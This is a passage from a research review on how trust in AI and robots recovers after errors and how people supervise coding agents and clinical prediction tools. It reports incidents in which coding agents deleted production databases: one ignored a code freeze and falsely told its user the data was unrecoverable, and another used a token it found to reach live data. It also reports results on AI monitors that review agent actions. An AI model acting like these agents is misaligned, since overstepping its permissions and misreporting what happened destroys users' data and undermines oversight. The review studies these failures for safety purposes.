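The kind of error may affect which apology people prefer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies. People generally preferred an explanation, but after career advice based on a gender stereotype, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the emotional harm. They had no clear preference after the chatbot invented a reference. Ashktorab and colleagues also argue that a scripted apology for significant harm may be insulting. That is plausible, but their experiment measured preferences rather than trust, and none of its errors did serious damage.

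### A frozen robot and a lost game

*Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an explanation helps equally after a minor and a more serious failure. The study analysed data from 97 people who took turns with a small humanoid robot to solve three tangram puzzles on a touchscreen. For 81 of them, the robot stuttered during the third puzzle and froze for 50 seconds. The game then either continued from the same point (the minor failure) or restarted from the first puzzle (the more serious one). The robot either said that a failure in its speech module had caused the problem or did not mention it.

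The average trust scores at the end were:

| | Robot explained | Robot did not explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game continued | 88.9 | 82.6 | +6.3 |
| Game restarted | 81.4 | 84.8 | −3.3 |

The 16 people who saw no failure gave an average score of 90.9.

The explanation raised trust when the game continued (p = .033) but had no significant effect when it restarted (p = .47). These two effects, shown in the last column, differ by 9.6 points, and the interaction was just significant (p = .045). After a restart, the results are compatible with anything from a drop in trust of about 10 points to a rise of about 3, so a benefit as large as the one in the continued game is unlikely.

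The "severe" failure was still very mild. Participants rated its impact on the task at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for the failure that let the game continue. They lost only time, so the result may not apply to errors that delete an archive or injure a patient.

People may also have found the explanation unconvincing after a restart because it left out what annoyed them. A faulty speech module explains why a robot stutters, but not why a touchscreen game loses everyone's progress.

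People whose game restarted also played all three puzzles with a working robot before rating it. This additional good performance might be why, when the robot offered no explanation, trust was no lower after a restart than after a continued game. The experiment therefore did not separate the two routes to recovery.

The measure of trust was weak too. Correia and colleagues dropped the questionnaire items "dependable" and "predictable" because they did not fit well with the others, even though a sudden freeze should cast doubt on both qualities. They also measured trust only before and after the whole session, so they could not observe it fall and recover.

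Esterwood and Robert found no other test of whether severity affects trust repair among the 22 studies in their 2022 review. Correia and colleagues describe an earlier online survey by Brooks and colleagues about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving taxi. After severe failures, people tended to want both help from a human and a way to get the task done, while after mild failures a way to get the task done was enough, but this tendency was not statistically significant. The evidence that severity affects repair therefore comes mostly from one experiment with a borderline result.

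### A planned test of humorous apologies

*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, October 2026) describes a design for another test but reports no results. The researchers plan to recruit 160 people to sort boxes online with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot will either deliver a box late, with a small loss of points, or fetch the wrong box, with a larger loss. It will then give an ordinary or humorous apology.

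The researchers expect humour to help after the minor error, a late box, but to help less or even backfire after the serious one, a wrong box, when a joke may seem to trivialise the problem. The key comparison is between how much humour helps after each error.

The researchers calculated that the planned experiment needs at least 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. Here, a medium effect means a complete reversal, with humour raising trust by half a standard deviation after the minor error and lowering it by the same amount after the serious one. If humour raised trust by half a standard deviation after the minor error but made no difference after the serious one, the experiment would need about 500 people, so as planned it could easily miss that effect.

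Fetching the wrong box may also seem a clearer sign of incompetence than arriving late, which would make it hard to separate the effect of severity from that of apparent incompetence. Most experiments on severe errors have this problem. Because every robot will apologise, the experiment can compare the two apologies but cannot test whether either is better than no apology. A stronger design would have the robot fetch the same wrong box in every group, vary only how much harm the mistake causes, and include a robot that does not apologise.

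### Unethical actions

Malfunctions mainly raise doubts about an AI teammate's ability. Schelble ran two experiments, each with a different group of colleagues, on conduct that raises doubts about honesty or goodwill.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) studied teams of two people and an AI teammate that a researcher secretly played. The AI teammate took either an ethical or an unethical action in each of three missions, and the researchers measured trust after every mission. Unethical actions affected nearly all the measures of trust, but by the third mission, trust in the AI teammate had returned to its level after the first mission.

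The recovery may have been only partial. Trust was first measured after the AI teammate's first action, so in teams with an unethical AI teammate, it had probably already fallen. These teammates continued to act unethically, so better conduct cannot explain a later rise in trust. People may have grown used to their behaviour, or started to judge them mainly by how well they did the task.

In the other experiment, reported in *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 40 teams completed three missions. The autonomous teammate apologised for its action or denied responsibility each time, but neither response effectively restored trust after an unethical action. By the third mission, people had good reason to doubt an apology, because the teammate had already apologised and then misbehaved again.

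The two results are compatible, since trust can rise between missions and still remain lower than in teams with an ethical teammate. Both experiments compared ethical with unethical actions, and neither varied how much harm the unethical actions did.

Expectations may also affect how people react to misconduct. The 14 US Air Force pilots interviewed for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* likened their role with a developing machine teammate to a parent's. They said they would feel responsible for its behaviour, so its unethical actions might not reduce their trust. They would be less forgiving of a mature teammate, and would want to understand how it processed information before trusting it again.

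### Malfunction or deliberate choice

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared explanations for the same harmful event. In a computer game, 44 students each completed two military missions, following a guide that was supposed to detect explosives. The guide was a virtual human for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the others. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of the student without injuring them.

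In one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5:

| | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | | | |
| Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
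| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice** | | | |
| Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After hearing about the weak sensor, students regained nearly all their belief in the guide's benevolence and integrity, and some of their belief in its ability. After hearing that the guide had chosen the risk, they thought it *less* benevolent than they had just after the explosion. The pattern was similar for human and robot guides. However, both guides were characters on a screen, and with only 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between them.

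Every group heard an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one. Students also walked safely for a while before the last rating, which may have restored some of their belief in the guide's ability. But they did this after both explanations, so it does not explain why their belief in the guide's benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

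The recovery in perceived ability after the malfunction may not have been well calibrated. Nobody told the students that the sensor had been repaired, so as far as they knew, it could miss the next explosive too. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

Students could not refuse to follow the guide, so the experiment did not measure reliance. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) measured behaviour by having 44 participants lend real money to a human or robot partner, who earned returns by collecting boxes in a maze. The partner later returned less because it played badly, broke its promise, or collected boxes that benefited only itself. The financial loss was the same in each case, and the reason for it made no significant difference to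 how much people lent. The groups were small, but the result suggests that lower ratings of goodwill may not change what people do.

Kox and colleagues did not vary severity either; every student experienced the same harmless explosion. Severity might affect trust more when the guide knowingly takes a risk than when it malfunctions. If a sensor fails, students can't judge the guide's goodwill from the size of the explosion. But if the guide knowingly risks a student's life to save two minutes, the severity of the possible harm is evidence of how little weight it gave to the student's safety. An experiment could test this by having the guide knowingly risk either a twisted ankle or a death.

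### Getting the work going again

A team also has to recover from the damage itself. Someone has to notice the error, undo what they can, and decide who should do which tasks in future. These steps can succeed while trust is still low.

A system can apologise for or correct an error only if someone or something detects it, as Correia and colleagues point out. Early detection can also limit the harm. For example, an administrator can restore a deleted folder only while a backup still exists.

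Undoing damage can restore trust more than words can because it reduces the loss. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which compensation was the most effective repair after a robot violated people's trust. It increased their trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced their discomfort. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* also cites research in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to correct its failure, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. Repairing damage also shows some competence, as when an assistant restores the right files. However, compensation cannot undo irreversible harm, such as a patient's death.

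The team may then need to divide the work differently. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with a sad face after failing at one of two tasks. The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. It improved people's views of the robot's communication more than their views of its competence. People's willingness to reallocate work fell after as few as two errors. The paper recommends that a robot switch to asking for human confirmation after repeated errors. The file-server assistant could go on listing duplicates while the administrator approves each deletion, so that work resumes before the administrator's trust has fully recovered.

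Low trust may last longer after irreversible harm, partly because people get less new evidence about the assistant. None of these experiments compared reversible with irreversible harm, so this is an inference. If the administrator can restore the deleted files, they can keep using the assistant under supervision with little risk, and each correct decision is further evidence that it is reliable. But if a patient dies after an overdose, the hospital may withdraw the dosing assistant that day. Staff then see no more of its proposals, so their trust stays low even if the assistant was good and the error very rare.

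The hospital could avoid this by having the assistant propose doses that nobody gives to patients and comparing them with the doses pharmacists choose. In the earlier example, about 460 proposals without another tenfold overdose would make the doctor as confident in the assistant as before the error. But that confidence may never have been high enough to justify using its doses without a check.

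## Supervision of coding agents and clinical tools in practice

The participants in most of these experiments had little to lose. At work, a programmer who lets an AI agent change a live database can lose a company's records, and a nurse who believes a wrong prediction can miss an emergency. How programmers and nurses behave can show whether people supervise AI more closely when real harm is possible, though it is much harder to tell why.

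### Deleted databases

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on a computer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

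By SaaStr's own account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the warnings did not remove its direct access to the production database, which held live data. Lemkin's team had not realised that the app also used this database for testing.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's quick-start guide described how to roll back an app, including its database. SaaStr later recovered the data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive offered a refund, and the company began to keep test and live databases separate. Lemkin kept using agents, and SaaStr later described more than ten production apps built with Replit and similar tools.

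In February 2026, a developer gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code more deliberate access, as alexeyondata recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The developer wanted to add a new website to the cloud setup that already ran a course platform. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The work used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The deletion happened in four steps:

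1. The file was still on the developer's old computer, so Terraform found nothing listed and began creating duplicates of everything.
2. The developer noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. The developer copied the old file across, and the agent started using it without the developer noticing. Terraform's list now included the live platform.
4. The agent proposed deleting everything on the list, since Terraform had created it. That sounded logical, and the developer let it go ahead.

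This destroyed two and a half years of coursework, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the developer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The developer still uses Claude Code but no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and reviews every plan by hand.

The developer had been paying attention and had already caught one mistake that evening. But the final command was dangerous only because a file had changed a little earlier, so reading the command alone would not have revealed the problem.

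PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database in April 2026 while its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which also deleted the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and used an access token the agent had found in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and had "no idea" it could delete data.

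The hosting company, Railway, confirms much of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account, which was not obvious when creating it. Deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours, but the route the agent took had no such delay until Railway added one afterwards. Railway restored the data from its own off-site backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, who said he would "absolutely use it every day", as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

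Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 unrestricted rights. The model mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish television show. The backup system had failed, so the season had to be cut again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

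Lemkin and Crane did not know that their agents' test work could reach live data in the way it did, so their cases do not show that they ignored the severity of what could go wrong. Participants in the virtual ramp experiment could see the drop, but a user who thinks an agent is working on a disposable copy sees no comparable danger. It is reasonable for a user who believes this to check very little.

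The changes made afterwards are also consistent with the cost model. The course developer restricted what the agent could do and added independent backups, while Replit and Railway made deletions harder to carry out or easier to undo. These changes reduce the probable loss from a mistake, so people can keep using an agent without believing it will make fewer mistakes. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that trust recovered.

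Lemkin, Crane and the course developer all got their data back, which must have made it easier to carry on. People who publish long accounts of such accidents may also be unusually keen on AI. Someone who lost everything and went back to working by hand would have less reason to write about it, so we cannot infer from these cases how users typically respond.

### How often people approve without looking

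Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records to see how people supervised Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since somebody who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often. Interrupting also can't prevent harm that happens too quickly, such as the deletion of a database in nine seconds.

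Does automatic approval become less common when more is at stake? Anthropic did not report approval rates by risk. The nearest thing is an analysis of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Some averages were:

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
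|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Few types of action scored high on both risk and autonomy. People might give agents less autonomy in risky work, but risky actions were rare overall, so we would expect few of them at any level of autonomy. The scores are also rough. Claude could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, and their risk score of 2.2 may seem low to people who have made such trades.

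The same analysis found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. But complexity is a poor measure of severity, since a simple change to one line of code might affect how a hospital calculates doses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a less favorable picture of human review. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. However, users rejected 39% of plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command out of context, but people may reject one because they dislike the design rather than because it seems dangerous.

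An approval rate of 97% can be reasonable. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do serious damage, and reading a command carefully takes ten seconds. Even if careful reading caught every dangerous command, the user would spend about 28 hours reading for each one caught. That effort would be worthwhile only if the damage were worse than losing 28 hours of the user's time. Losing a company's database usually is, but losing a scratch file is far less serious. A sensible user would therefore approve most commands quickly and slow down for the few that could reach live data.

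To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look harmful:

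| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode stopped alone. The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

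This is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive requests, but poor evidence about severity. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the command ran. They might have read more carefully with their own company's data at risk. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

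Anthropic's data from real sessions includes a measure of severity, but it compares methods of review. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Here "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work had good reason to prefer manual approval. If more of them did choose it, the comparison would make manual review look worse than it is.

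There is little independent evidence. Anthropic's February study cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents, and a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar's result agrees with Anthropic's finding on experience, but neither cited study shows whether the same person supervises an agent more closely when a mistake would be worse.

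Approval statistics will also become harder to interpret because, in August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Someone who never sees a permission request may trust the agent, trust the system that reviews it, or not have looked at the settings. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

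### Nurses and misleading predictions

In medicine, the most relevant evidence comes from a large experiment rather than usage records. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged ten past intensive care cases (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*). The full paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

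For each patient, participants saw vital signs, laboratory results and basic personal details, then rated how concerned they were on a ten-point scale. They worked under four conditions:

- without AI
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- with AI annotations marking the data that mattered most
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Good performance meant high concern for patients who became emergencies and low concern for those who did not. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

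Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between ratings of the two kinds of patient. After a 120% fall, someone who normally rates emergencies 3 points above other cases would rate them 0.6 points below. Morey and colleagues do report that participants mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, including in cases that people without AI found easy.

The annotations pointed to the underlying data, so they could have helped participants spot a bad prediction, but adding them made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) mentions that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thought "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have misled participants less.

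Morey and colleagues argue that the AI's prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think the participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the AI. Their explanation resembles the laboratory finding that people can take longer over a decision and still follow wrong advice, although the nursing study did not vary the stakes.

The benefits of accurate predictions can outweigh the harm from misleading ones on average. Using the midpoint of each range, a tool that was always either at its best or at its worst would have no net effect on average performance if it were right about 64% of the time. But that average counts a false alarm and a missed emergency equally, so a hospital's average performance could improve while more patients died.

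The ten cases included both emergencies and non-emergencies, but the published figures compare accurate with misleading predictions rather than the two kinds of case. No clinical study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared clinicians' reliance on AI in mild and serious cases while keeping the quality of the advice the same.

It would be difficult to study how the severity of harm affects nurses' reliance on an early warning tool, because nurses do not know in advance which cases are serious. The tool is supposed to predict that. If it wrongly gives a patient a low risk, it also removes the nurse's main reason to check its answer. Severity can only make people more careful if they can recognise it. Drug dosing is easier to study, because a doctor knows that a blood thinner is dangerous before the AI proposes a dose.

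### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Users of coding agents often approve actions without reading them, and nurses often follow misleading predictions. These findings cannot be compared on a common scale, because the coding records count approvals of actions, most of which were harmless, and the nursing study measured changes in a rating of concern. They therefore do not show that people are equally careless with data and with patients, or that severity makes no difference.

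The people and their responsibilities also differ. Lemkin and Crane ran their own businesses and chose their own tools, although Crane's customers suffered too. A nurse usually works with whatever the hospital has installed. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses appear increasingly wary of AI tools and that they "still carry the risk" when alerts misfire. Their wariness might come from the danger to patients, but it could also come from fear of blame or resentment at having no say. Most participants in the nursing study were students, and they were judging past cases, so a mistake could not injure a patient or end a career.

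Checking an AI's work is usually easier in software than in medicine. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas verifying a medical answer may take a great deal of effort or the same expertise that produced it. The database cases are an exception, since nobody can safely test a deletion by running it on live data. Many mistakes with data are also easier to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, and even deleted databases were often recovered. A nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient may get a second chance when another alarm sounds, but has no equivalent of a backup for undoing harm that has already occurred.

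The AI's role also differs, as it did with the file-server and dosing assistants. The coding agents made the deletions themselves, while the clinical tool only offered a prediction.

No published study seems to have directly compared how people supervise AI when the potential harm is financial loss and when it is a patient's death. Morey and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by the research group METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had been faster. Their paper notes that a software delay costs money, while a mistake in intensive care can kill a patient. However, METR measured speed and Morey and colleagues measured clinical judgement, so the comparison illustrates the difference in stakes but does not test how it affects supervision.

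Hospital software would allow a fairer test than comparing programmers with nurses. Researchers could ask the same hospital programmers to review a coding agent's proposed changes to two database tables, one holding billing codes and the other patients' drug allergies, with the same error hidden in both changes. The programmers' training, the commands, the backups and the work needed to find the error would all stay the same. The programmers might still expect more blame for a mistake with the allergies, so the researchers would need to ask about that separately. If the programmers opened more records before approving the change to the allergy table, and rated the agent as equally competent in both cases, the threat of injury would be a much more convincing explanation for the extra checking than it is in any comparison between the two professions.
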